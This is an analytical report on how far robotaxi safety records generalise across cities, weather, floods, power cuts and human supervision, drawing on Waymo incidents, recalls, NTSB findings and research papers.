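Cameras on school buses in Austin recorded 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars between 19 August and 14 November 2025, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that in one case a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more illegal passes between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). None of the cars hit anyone.

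Waymo traced the problem to a software release of 20 August that reached most of the fleet in mid-September. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior, so a car that had correctly stopped for a bus could then calculate that it was in the bus's way and move on.

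Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and decided in December to file a recall. But the faulty release doesn't seem to explain every case. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, while the two school districts had recorded 25 violations by then. Atlanta's count also began in May, three months before the release.

#### After the fix

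In a letter of 20 November, Austin's school district said that five violations had occurred that month after Waymo's updates, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). Some of the cars involved may not yet have had the fix, because Waymo did not finish installing it until 17 November. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the district had issued 25 tickets by early March, six more than the number of violations up to 14 November. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving during school pick-up and drop-off hours, but Waymo refused.

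One of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus whose lights were flashing and asked a remote worker whether the signals were active. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the worker wrongly answered "No" and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

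NHTSA had opened an investigation in October 2025, and the NTSB opened its own in January 2026. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA began a further inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. It said most of the incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. But most of Austin's tickets came before the fix, so NHTSA is probably counting a different set of incidents. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), but schools were closed for part of that time.

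#### Whether the failure was local

The faulty software was in use across the fleet, though these cases are often described as Austin's problem. Austin's bus drivers hadn't reported any of the cars. The district found the violations only when it reviewed its camera footage after hearing about a case in Atlanta, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. Similar violations could have gone unnoticed in cities without such cameras.

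When NHTSA opened its first investigation, it judged that similar incidents had likely happened before, because Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles and were adding about two million a week. The school-bus cases are therefore better evidence of a fault that did not show up in the crash record than of anything unusual about Austin's streets. Local conditions may still have contributed, since in December Waymo collected data on the district's buses, apparently to help its cars recognise their signals.

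Waymo says that its cars perform better around school buses than human drivers do. Its chief safety officer said that human drivers in Austin had illegally passed school buses more than 10,000 times a year, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas*. At the pace of its first 25 tickets, Waymo would have about one violation for every 300 by human drivers. Its cars would have the better rate only if they made up more than about 1 in 300 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, and Waymo didn't give that share in its statement.

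Travis Pickford, the assistant chief of the district's police, told The Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket. Waymo's cars kept reoffending, because every car with the same software can make the same mistake. But one successful repair can also correct the whole fleet, including the cars in cities where no one had noticed the problem.

### Crash rates in four cities

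A more general test is whether the same fleet crashes equally often in different places. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang asks what an insurer should charge for robotaxis in a city where they have never driven. The paper uses data on 648 Waymo crashes that companies reported under the SGO between June 2025 and April 2026.

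| City | Estimated miles (millions) | Crashes | Crashes per million miles | Blended rate | Credibility weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 134 | 2.90 | 4.37 | 0.455 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 254 | 6.98 | 6.14 | 0.394 |
| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 186 | 7.23 | 6.11 | 0.315 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 74 | 10.15 | 6.12 | 0.115 |

These rates count every SGO crash, including minor bumps, so they are useful mainly for comparing cities, and only if the mileage is right.

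#### The mileage estimates

Jang had no count of the miles driven in each city during those months. The paper estimates a total of 116 million and divides it in proportion to each city's share of all Waymo's driverless miles through 2025. Those shares include years when Phoenix had many robotaxis and Austin had few or none. Public service in Austin began only in March 2025, so the method probably assigns too many miles to Phoenix and too few to Austin.

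The city totals that IIHS used for the end of 2024 and those that Waymo published for June 2026 allow a rough correction. Phoenix accounted for about 30% of the miles added in the four cities between those dates, San Francisco 31%, Los Angeles 29% and Austin 10%. Dividing the 116 million miles in those proportions lowers Austin's rate from 10.15 to about 6.6 and Los Angeles's from 7.23 to about 5.5, raises Phoenix's to about 3.8, and leaves San Francisco's near 7.0.

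The highest rate is thus about 1.8 times the lowest, down from 3.5 times. Austin no longer stands out, but Phoenix's rate is still low, and with 134 crashes this is unlikely to be chance. An insurer that applied Phoenix's rate to San Francisco would expect only about half the crashes that occurred there.

#### The credibility weight

Insurers often have too little data from a new place to trust it alone. They therefore blend the local rate with the average for all places:

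blended rate = Z × local rate + (1 − Z) × average rate.

The credibility weight Z, between 0 and 1, equals w/(w + K), where w is the local mileage and K is the mileage at which the local record gets half the weight. For Austin, the blended rate is 0.115 × 10.15 + 0.885 × 5.59, or 6.12 crashes per million miles. The four-city average gets nearly nine-tenths of the weight.

The weights in the table imply that K is about 56 million miles, so even Phoenix's record gets slightly less than half the weight. K is large when crash rates within a city fluctuate a lot or when the cities differ little from one another. Some of the fluctuation in these data may come from the estimated mileage, in which case the weights are too low. But if 56 million is about right, a city adding miles at Austin's recent pace would need about four years to reach it, and the software would have changed many times by then.

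#### The similarity measure

A simple average gives every city equal weight in a forecast for a new one. Jang tries to improve on this by measuring how similar the cities are, so that a forecast for Boston can depend more on San Francisco than on Phoenix.

The method divides seven cities into 5,239 hexagons, each about 460 metres across, and describes each hexagon by its roads, junctions, traffic signals, land use, population, commuting habits and past crashes. A small neural network converts each description into 32 numbers. During training, it learns to give similar numbers to hexagons where human drivers crash about equally often. Averaging a city's hexagons gives a single point for the city, and the similarity of two cities is

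S = exp(−d²/2ℓ²),

where d is the distance between their points and ℓ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Identical cities would score 1. Boston and San Francisco score 0.87, and Denver scores 0.76 with Austin.

Austin and Phoenix score 0.91, the highest similarity among the four cities with crash data, yet Austin has the highest crash rate in the table and Phoenix the lowest. The mileage problem explains part of this gap, but after the rough correction Austin's rate is still about 1.7 times Phoenix's. One reason for the mismatch may be that the network learns from human crashes. In the IIHS data, human drivers crashed more often in Phoenix than in San Francisco, while Waymo's cars crashed more often in San Francisco. Jang acknowledges that the measure may miss risks specific to automated cars, such as construction zones and emergency vehicles.

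To test the measure, Jang fitted the model to three cities, used it to predict the fourth, and repeated this for each city. A score closer to zero means a better prediction. A model with one average rate for every city scored −133.2. A model that let cities differ but ignored their similarity scored −28.2, and one that used the similarity measure scored −30.2. Letting cities differ greatly improved the predictions, but the similarity measure didn't improve them further.

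The measure may still be useful despite that result, because four cities provide only four predictions. When Jang simulated data in which the measure was correct by design, about a quarter of the four-city tests with 648 crashes still showed no advantage for it. More crashes in the same cities wouldn't solve this, since the result depends mostly on which four cities are in the sample. A test would need about twelve cities to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage over a simpler measure based on the raw features.

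Waymo was operating in 14 cities by September 2026, so a shortage of cities is no longer the main obstacle to testing whether a record in one city holds in another. At the end of June, its safety page gave separate mileage for only five areas. A fair test would need mileage for each city and month, which would also make it possible to calculate the rates without guesswork.

#### The forecasts for new cities

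The model's forecasts are 0.68 crashes per million miles in Miami, 0.98 in Denver and 1.18 in Boston. All three are far below Phoenix's 2.90, the lowest rate in the table, and nothing about the three cities suggests that Waymo's cars would crash so rarely there.

The forecasts for new cities are probably too low because their formula leaves out the factor for software version. The model calculates a crash rate by multiplying a baseline of about 1 by factors for road and weather conditions, the city and the software version. For the version that accounts for about 99% of the records, the version factor is e^1.81, or about 6.1. Without it, the forecasts stay close to the baseline. Multiplying them by 6.1 gives about 4.1 for Miami, 6.0 for Denver and 7.2 for Boston, which are within the range of the observed rates. This correction is approximate because the model estimates the baseline and the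 version factor together.

The version factor is doubtful. It implies that the main version crashes about 14 to 16 times as often as the other two. Public data don't include the miles each version drove, so the factor may reflect how the model divides the miles among versions more than any real difference in driving.

Because of this omission, an insurer using the forecasts could mistake an ordinary start for a dangerous one. Jang shows how an insurer would update them after the first million miles in a new city, and treats three crashes as a bad result, but Waymo had roughly that rate in Phoenix, its best city in these data. The 95% range for Miami also spans a factor of 250, from 0.045 to 11.3 crashes per million miles. Waymo already carries passengers there, so its actual crash count and mileage would be far more informative than the forecast.

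## Whether a record in fair weather holds in rain, snow or disruption

Conditions also change within a city where a fleet already operates. A storm can flood a junction within an hour, and a power cut can switch off its traffic lights. Most of the driverless record comes from ordinary days in places with little or no snow, so it is weak evidence of how the car handles snow, floods or power cuts, unless there is reason to think it drives as well in them as it does on ordinary days.

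### What weather does to the sensors

Waymo's cars have three main kinds of sensor. Cameras record light from the scene, lidar times the return of laser pulses, and radar does much the same with radio waves. Weather affects them differently:

| Condition | Cameras | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Drops blur the lens, and wet roads reflect lights | Drops scatter the pulses, and wet asphalt reflects them away from the car | Little loss except in a downpour |
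| Fog | Contrast fades with distance | Pulses lose light on the way out and on the way back | Almost no loss |
| Falling snow | Flakes hide distant objects and stick to the lens | Flakes return false points | Little loss, unless wet snow covers the sensor |
| Low sun | Glare washes out part of the image | More background noise | None |
| Spray from other vehicles | Hides the vehicle ahead | Can look like a solid object | Little loss |

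In fog, the share of light that survives a distance d is roughly

T = e^(−βd),

where β is larger in thicker fog. If visibility is the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, β is about 3 divided by the visibility. With a visibility of 100 metres, a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps e^(−1.5), or 22%, of their normal contrast in a camera image. A lidar pulse has to cross the same fog twice, so only e^(−3), or 5%, of the usual return reaches the sensor.

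Radar still works in fog because its waves, about 4 mm long, are hundreds of times longer than fog droplets are wide. But its picture is coarse. It can't read a sign or detect lane paint, and it may not separate a pedestrian from the parked car beside them.

### Snow on the road

Snow hides lane lines and kerbs. A car with a detailed map can calculate where the lines are from its own position, which it often finds by matching buildings, poles and kerbs to the map. Snowbanks change some of those shapes. Even a perfect map may not show where to drive, because people tend to follow the tracks of earlier cars, which can run across the painted lanes.

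Snow and ice also lengthen the distance a car needs to stop. After the brakes take hold, that distance is

d = v² / (2μg),

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration of gravity and μ is the friction between tyre and road. With typical values for μ, the braking distances are:

| Surface | μ | From 40 km/h | From 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.7 | 9 m | 20 m |
| Wet asphalt | 0.5 | 13 m | 28 m |
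| Packed snow | 0.2 | 31 m | 71 m |
| Ice | 0.1 | 63 m | 142 m |

Poor visibility and slippery roads can combine. If a car in fog detects a pedestrian only at 50 metres, it can stop in time from 60 km/h on wet asphalt, but on ice it can do so only from about 36 km/h or less.

In their analysis of the self-parking car, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance distinguish falling snow, which affects whether the car detects an object, from snow on the road, which affects how well it brakes. They grade snowfall by visibility and count it as heavy when visibility is below 500 metres. A limit on falling snow alone would therefore permit driving the morning after a snowfall, when the air is clear but the road is icy.

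### Why more sensors help only in part

As an invented example, suppose cameras, lidar and radar each miss 1 pedestrian in 100. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same pedestrian once in a million cases. In a snowstorm, each might miss 1 in 10, and all three would miss 1 in 1,000 if their errors were still independent. They probably wouldn't be, because the same snow affects all three sensors. If snow covered all three in 1 case in 100, the car would miss at least 1 pedestrian in 100, however good each sensor was on its own.

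When sensors disagree, the software also has to choose which data to use, and it can wrongly reject accurate data, as Cruise's software did with the lidar data on the articulated bus. Better sensors don't give the car more grip on an icy road.

Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes remedies for some of these problems. Heating elements and an automatic cleaning system keep the sensors clear. The software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and bare road, and when it detects low traction it adjusts speed, acceleration and braking. Each car also shares weather information with the rest of the fleet in its city.

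These measures are sensible, but the post gives no figures for how well they work. The general-purpose models that Ünal and colleagues tested often misnamed the weather in photographs. Waymo's purpose-built software may do much better, but outsiders can't judge that without an error rate.

### What Waymo did before its first winter service

By October 2025, Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snow, including in upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra. It practised losing traction on ice at closed courses and simulated rare events, such as the previous winter's snowfall in New Orleans.

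That mileage is useful for finding faults and training the software, but it is far too small to measure the rate of injury crashes. For example, even if a fleet drove 50,000 snowy miles without an injury, the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 60 injury crashes per million miles, about 16 times Waymo's human benchmark.

Waymo tested in Denver during the winter of 2025–26, with people in the driver's seat, to gain experience of winter conditions. But the season was warm and dry, according to Denver7's *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* (2026). Waymo replied that its cars had met lake-effect snow in the Midwest and freezing rain in the Northeast that season, and that what one vehicle learns benefits the whole fleet. This argument is plausible for sensors and grip, since ice is as slippery in Denver as in those regions, but weaker for local matters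 such as how soon Denver ploughs its side streets.

Waymo removed the driver in Denver in summer, after a winter with little snow. The public service that followed covers 60 square miles, according to CBS News' *Waymo begins offering rides in Denver*. In late November, Waymo was still testing its vehicles in snow and winter conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026).

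This order is reasonable if Waymo keeps its driverless cars off snowy roads until the tests are done. Waymo says it bases its guidelines for when its cars will operate on local conditions. But Denver's driverless miles from July to September can't show whether the cars are ready for January weather.

Tesla's published ODD includes some snowfall, but the company has little evidence from bad weather. Its cars drove only about 112,000 of their first 3.1 million driverless miles in rain. There were no injuries in those rainy miles by Tesla's narrow definition, but the upper bound on the rate is still about 27 injury crashes per million miles, seven times Waymo's human benchmark.

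### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove in. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the software could do this on any higher-speed road, and a car that enters deep water can lose control. Waymo recalled its fifth- and sixth-generation systems on 3,791 vehicles.

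The sensors had detected the water, so the fault was in the car's response. Stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, because the driver behind may not expect it. Slowing without stopping may have been a compromise between that risk and the risk of driving into the water, though the recall report doesn't give a cause.

Waymo narrowed the ODD the same day as an interim remedy. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads when flooding was likely. It also temporarily suspended service in San Antonio and said it was working on more software safeguards, according to Transport Topics (2026). The restrictions made cars less likely to encounter deep water but did not improve how they responded to it.

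Waymo paused service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio in May because of trouble with flooded streets, according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) says the Atlanta pause came after a car drove into a flooded street, even though Waymo had already made its update. The recall's restrictions applied to higher-speed roads, so that street may not have been covered, or the controls may have missed it.

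#### The storms of November 2026

On 18 November, downtown San Francisco received 58.7 mm of rain, the most for that date since 1918, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo had followed the storm for hours and already reduced its fleet, but at least five cars got stuck on flooded streets, by the mayor's count, and some blocked traffic. Waymo suspended the whole Bay Area service shortly after 11 a.m.

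That rain averaged 2.4 mm an hour over 24 hours, just inside the imaginary robotaxi company's limit of 2.5 mm, but it fell in bursts, with the heaviest in the morning. Flooding stopped the cars. It depends on how much water has built up and how well the drains work, so a street can stay flooded after the rain has eased. An ODD that limits only the rate of rainfall doesn't cover this hazard, even if the rate is measured perfectly every hour.

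The stalls may be some improvement since April, because a car that stops at a flood does less harm than one that drives into it at speed. But some cars stopped with water already around them. Infobae reported that one passenger told the San Francisco Chronicle her car had stopped in a completely flooded intersection.

Five days later, Waymo paused the service again, this time before the bad weather arrived. According to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026), the company cited forecasts of severe storms, unusually high tides and the city's request that people avoid unnecessary travel. The pause was probably the right decision, because stalled cars on 18 November had blocked streets that emergency crews might need.

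### How pausing changes the record

If a company keeps its cars off the road in storms, its crash rate excludes storm miles. Suppose a car has 0.6 injury crashes per million miles in ordinary weather and 6 in storms, and storms make up 2% of the miles it could drive. If it drives in everything, its overall rate is 0.98 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 6, or about 0.71. If it stays in the depot during storms, its rate is 0.6, which is about 15% lower even though the software is the same.

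The human benchmark still includes such storms, because people keep driving in them and their crashes count in the annual figures. This gives Waymo a small advantage. If 2% of human miles fell in such storms and people crashed five times as often in them, removing those miles and crashes would lower the injury benchmark from 3.77 to about 3.49, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes from 82% to 81%.

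So pausing service explains almost none of Waymo's lead over human drivers. It mainly changes which miles the record includes. The remaining storm miles come mostly from the hours before the company reacted, when the usual problem is a stalled car, which is not a crash. After a recall that narrows the ODD, new miles are also a little easier, so a falling crash rate wouldn't prove that the car's driving had improved.

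Pausing service is not a fault. But if staff use a forecast to decide when to call the cars in, the record partly reflects their judgment and contains little evidence about what the cars would do if the forecast were wrong.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

A substation fire in San Francisco, one of Waymo's most familiar cities, cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses on 20 December 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic signals went out at many junctions. Videos showed some Waymo cars stopping at the dark lights with their hazard lights blinking, and others stopped in the middle of the junction while drivers swerved around them.

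Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, which is what drivers there are supposed to do. A car may first ask a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and it waits for the answer. In a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) set out what happened:

- At noon, the first signals went dark. For some hours the cars had no notable trouble with them.
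- At about 3 p.m., Waymo began calling cars back because its own depots had lost power.
- At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number, and answers took longer. Some cars stood waiting at junctions and added to the congestion.
- At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service. It resumed the next day except where the power was still out.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent at least some time driving in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that counted as needing outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Emergency workers moved two of the cars.

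Waymo says that some of the stops came from ordinary congestion or other drivers' behaviour rather than dark signals, and that nobody can be certain in every case that the car needed help. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, there would have been fewer than one long stop for every four crossings.

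The cars could therefore handle a dark signal, and did so thousands of times, but the arrangement for handling very many at once failed. Waymo says its confirmation requests had worked during smaller outages, but that record didn't carry over to a larger one in the same city. An ODD could list dark signals as permitted without revealing this problem, because the list has no entry for several hundred cars meeting them at the same time.

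Fortune reported that Phil Koopman called the episode an "operational management failure". That fits Waymo's timeline, in which the first traffic signals went dark almost six hours before the company suspended service. A company that had planned for a long outage might have started clearing its cars from the streets before the requests piled up.

The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, objects to where the cars stopped. He says a car arguably belongs at Level 3 if it waits for help by pausing in a traffic lane in a way that a human driver wouldn't. He would set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. He also noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if each car treats its problem as separate.

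#### What Waymo changed

Waymo apologised at a city hearing, according to the city's transport authority, SFCTA. Officials and the company agreed at the hearing that emergency crews were doing too much of the work of removing disabled cars.

Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in cars' requests for confirmation at dark traffic signals, so that staff can react sooner. It can also tell its cars that an area is blacked out. According to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), cars that receive this message no longer need to ask for confirmation at a dark signal.

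This directly addresses the cause that Waymo identified. It also removes a check that Waymo added out of caution, so the cars' own decisions at dark junctions now matter more. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars make these decisions well, but an unknown share of the crossings had human confirmation. The change also depends on the message reaching the cars, and Smith points out that a power cut could take down wireless networks too.

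A fix for power cuts doesn't cover other disruptions. In November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after several incidents, and Waymo then stopped driving on freeways in every state. In one incident, three driverless cars entered an active construction zone. In another, according to ABC News, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles as they attempted to block Interstate 280. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. Like the power cut, the police blockade was a temporary change to an otherwise familiar road, and a crash rate would not have included either event.

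### Reusing winter evidence in summer

A company with a good driving record in one season would like to count some of it towards the next. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes a way to give the old evidence partial weight. Its example is a car that has driven in a city during winter and must now be judged for summer. The car and the streets stay the same, and only the frequency of rain, darkness and other conditions changes.

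The method counts scenarios instead of miles. A scenario is a short episode of driving, such as crossing a junction while a pedestrian approaches. Let A be the chance of failure in a random winter scenario and B the chance in a random summer one. The goal is to show that B is no more than 1 in 1,000. The assessor starts with these assumptions:

- There is an 80% chance that A is at most 1 in 10,000, and the same for B.
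- There is a 90% chance that B is no higher than A, meaning that summer is no worse than winter.
- The car has had no failures in the scenarios counted so far.

The 90% is a judgment rather than a measurement. The researchers support it with the shares of adverse scenarios, 14% in winter and 9% in summer. Those shares are a reason to believe it, but every adverse scenario counts equally in them. If summer had fewer adverse scenarios but more of the kind this car handles badly, B could still be higher than A.

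Many probability distributions fit these assumptions. An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts with one of them, called a prior, and updates it with the evidence. The conservative method uses every prior that fits and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives. Its main attraction is that an assessor doesn't have to defend a precise prior.

Take 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter ones. In the worst case, the 80% sits exactly at 1 in 10,000 and the remaining 20% sits just above 1 in 1,000, where the car fails the claim but is hardest to catch. The confidence is then

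C = 0.8 × 0.9999²⁰⁰ / (0.8 × 0.9999²⁰⁰ + 0.2 × 0.999²⁰⁰),

which is 0.784 / (0.784 + 0.164), or about 83%.

A winter record gives indirect evidence about summer. If the car fails in more than 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios, and summer is no worse than winter, it fails at least that often in winter too and has at most a 37% chance of completing 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure. A winter without failures is therefore evidence against such a high failure rate in summer. It isn't evidence against the remaining 10% chance that summer is the worse season, so the benefit levels off however long the winter record gets.

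Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report that adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios to 200 clean summer ones raises the confidence from 84.4% to about 89.9%. They calculate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, or roughly eight winter scenarios for each summer one.

Their percentages seem slightly too high for the assumptions they state. The worst case above gives 82.7% without winter evidence and 84.7% with it. By this calculation, the winter record adds as much confidence as about 160 summer scenarios, which is similar to their equivalence even though the gain in confidence is smaller.

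Most of the confidence also comes from the starting assumption. An assessor who began with no opinion would need about 3,000 summer scenarios without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. In this example, the assessor was 80% sure before the car had driven. The example also assumes that the software doesn't change between seasons, which is unrealistic for a robotaxi fleet. The researchers leave software changes to later work.

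### From summer to winter

The argument works only when a company moves from harder conditions to easier ones. A company that has driven in summer and wants to open in winter would need to believe that winter is no worse, but the weather statistics that made the assessor 90% confident about summer count against that belief.

Suppose a car has 1,000 clean summer scenarios and 200 clean winter ones, and an assessor is 90% confident that summer is the easier season. In the worst case, the summer record doesn't raise confidence about winter at all, because a car that is nearly perfect on dry roads but fails on ice is consistent with both the assessor's belief and the clean summer record.

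Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of winter scenarios involve snow on the road, and that the car fails in 10% of those and never otherwise. It would have a clean record over any distance in a summer without snow, but it would fail in 1 in 200 winter scenarios, five times the limit in the claim.

Rain is a better case for reusing a summer record, because it falls in both seasons. If a car fails only in rain, and rain makes up 9% of summer scenarios and 14% of winter ones, its winter failure rate is about 1.6 times its summer rate. An assessor could multiply the summer bound by 1.6 and apply it to rainy winter driving, provided that winter rain is no heavier and the cars weren't kept off the road during the worst summer storms. If they were, the summer record covers only lighter rain, and the multiplication doesn't work.

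The same reasoning could apply to Denver. Many winter days there are dry, and the summer record is fair evidence for those days, with some allowance for the longer hours of darkness. Until Waymo's driverless cars have driven on packed snow and ice, the company has to rely on its supervised tests and simulation for those conditions.

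## What human help in the car or from afar conceals

A safety driver affects a test car's crash record just as a Tesla owner who takes over does. As an invented example, suppose a supervised fleet has 1 injury crash per million miles, about a quarter of Waymo's human benchmark. If its safety drivers catch 99 of every 100 errors that would cause such a crash, the software alone would have 100 crashes per million miles, so the drivers make it look a hundred times safer than it is. If they caught only 98, the fleet's crash rate would double.

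Human help also raises the mileage needed to assess the software's own safety. By the 3/n rule, about 800,000 driverless miles without an injury crash bring the upper bound on the crash rate down to Waymo's human benchmark. If a safety driver catches 99 of every 100 errors, getting the same bound for the software alone would take about 80 million miles without an injury crash, and the company would have to know that its drivers caught that share.

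### Why people are poor at watching automation

Psychologists call it automation complacency when a person fails to monitor an automated system closely enough, usually because the system rarely fails. Federal crash investigators at the NTSB reviewed the research in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Researchers have found complacency in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation crashes, and the NTSB found it in the grounding of a passenger ship. Complacency is less of a problem in simple tasks, and people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare.

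In a 1993 experiment that the NTSB cites, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had volunteers do several jobs at once in 30-minute sessions of simulated flight. The volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges, and they had to notice when it missed a fault. After about 20 minutes, volunteers whose system's reliability stayed constant caught far fewer of its failures than those whose system's reliability varied. People caught the failures well when watching the gauges was their only task.

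That last result suggests that a safety driver who only watches the road will do better than one who also takes notes on a tablet. But volunteers in such an experiment meet several failures in a session, while a safety driver may go much longer without meeting one. Suppose a safety driver covers 150 miles in a shift and the software makes one dangerous error every 10,000 miles. The driver would meet an error about every 67 shifts. If the software improved to match Waymo's human benchmark, the wait would be about 1,770 shifts, or roughly seven years of work. No laboratory experiment lasts that long, so the results don't show what share of errors a safety driver would catch.

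### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph on a regular test route, with one operator behind the wheel. NTSB reconstructed the last few seconds:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
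| About 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The system detected the pedestrian, about 350 feet ahead |
| 3.9 | The car left a curve, and the pedestrian came within an attentive driver's usual field of view |
| 1.2 | The system determined that a collision was imminent, but held back the brakes for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

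The system kept reclassifying the woman as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other". Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't calculate where she was heading. It also had no way to predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk.

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because the system often raised false alarms, and they relied on the operator to act during it. If hard braking could no longer prevent a crash, the system didn't brake hard even to soften the impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the Volvo's radar could interfere with the test system's radar.

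An attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and start reacting in time to avoid the crash. This operator was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. Earlier that evening, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

Uber had little idea how well its operators were watching the road. Cameras faced them, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. The operator in the crash had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, had no reprimands, and had recently received a reward for her performance. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, so one person had to both watch the road and enter notes on a screen.

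The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as the source of several contributing causes. It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. But she was streaming a show, which was a deliberate breach of the rules, so the case is weak evidence of how long a conscientious driver can stay alert. It is better evidence that a company can run a large test programme without knowing what share of errors its drivers would catch.

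Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing mid-block. If the operators slowed the car for them, the company could have built a good record on that road even though its software couldn't predict a jaywalker's path.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. It also installed cameras to alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. In a summary of the case, the NTSB recommended requiring developers to submit a safety assessment to NHTSA before testing on public roads, and having NHTSA check their plans for monitoring operators. Such monitoring would help people interpret supervised miles, because it records how much of the time anyone was watching the road.

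### Disengagement reports

A disengagement is a change from automated to human control, started by the person or by the system. For years, California required companies with testing permits to report annually how many miles they had driven in automated mode, how often the system had disengaged and why. Using these reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement would mean little.

The two state accounts of the old rule differ on what companies had to count. The California State Assembly says a disengagement counted only if the technology failed or safety required the driver to take over immediately. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, companies had to report any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. Under the Assembly's definition, each company had to judge which takeovers safety had required.

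A company's disengagement rate depends as much on its instructions to safety drivers as on its definition of a disengagement. Suppose two companies each drive 100,000 miles with identical software. The first tells its safety drivers to take over at the first doubt, and they do so 200 times. The second tells them to wait until a crash looks likely, which makes its tests more dangerous, and they take over 20 times. The second company then reports 5,000 miles per disengagement against the first company's 500, so its software looks ten times better even though it is the same.

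Routes also differ, and a quiet suburb produces fewer takeovers than a city centre. Once a company had a deployment permit, the rule didn't apply to its vehicles, so the comparison left out commercial robotaxi trips.

California dropped the reports in its April 2026 rules. California DMV explains that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights", and that commenters had asked for a narrower measure to avoid reporting routine takeovers. Companies now report their total miles and three kinds of event:

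- A system failure is a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably. Companies report those in which a test driver took over.
- A hard-braking event is one in which the car brakes at more than 5 m/s², about half the acceleration of gravity, for at least half a second and loses at least 3 m/s (7 mph). It counts only during testing and only on roads with limits of 35 mph or more.
- A vehicle immobilization occurs when a driverless car stops in a travel lane, can't continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely.

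These definitions are clearer than the old one, but each has a gap. If the software is running normally but misjudges an oncoming car's speed, and the driver takes over, that may not count as a malfunction, even though it bears on readiness. The braking rule leaves out slow city streets, where robotaxis do much of their driving.

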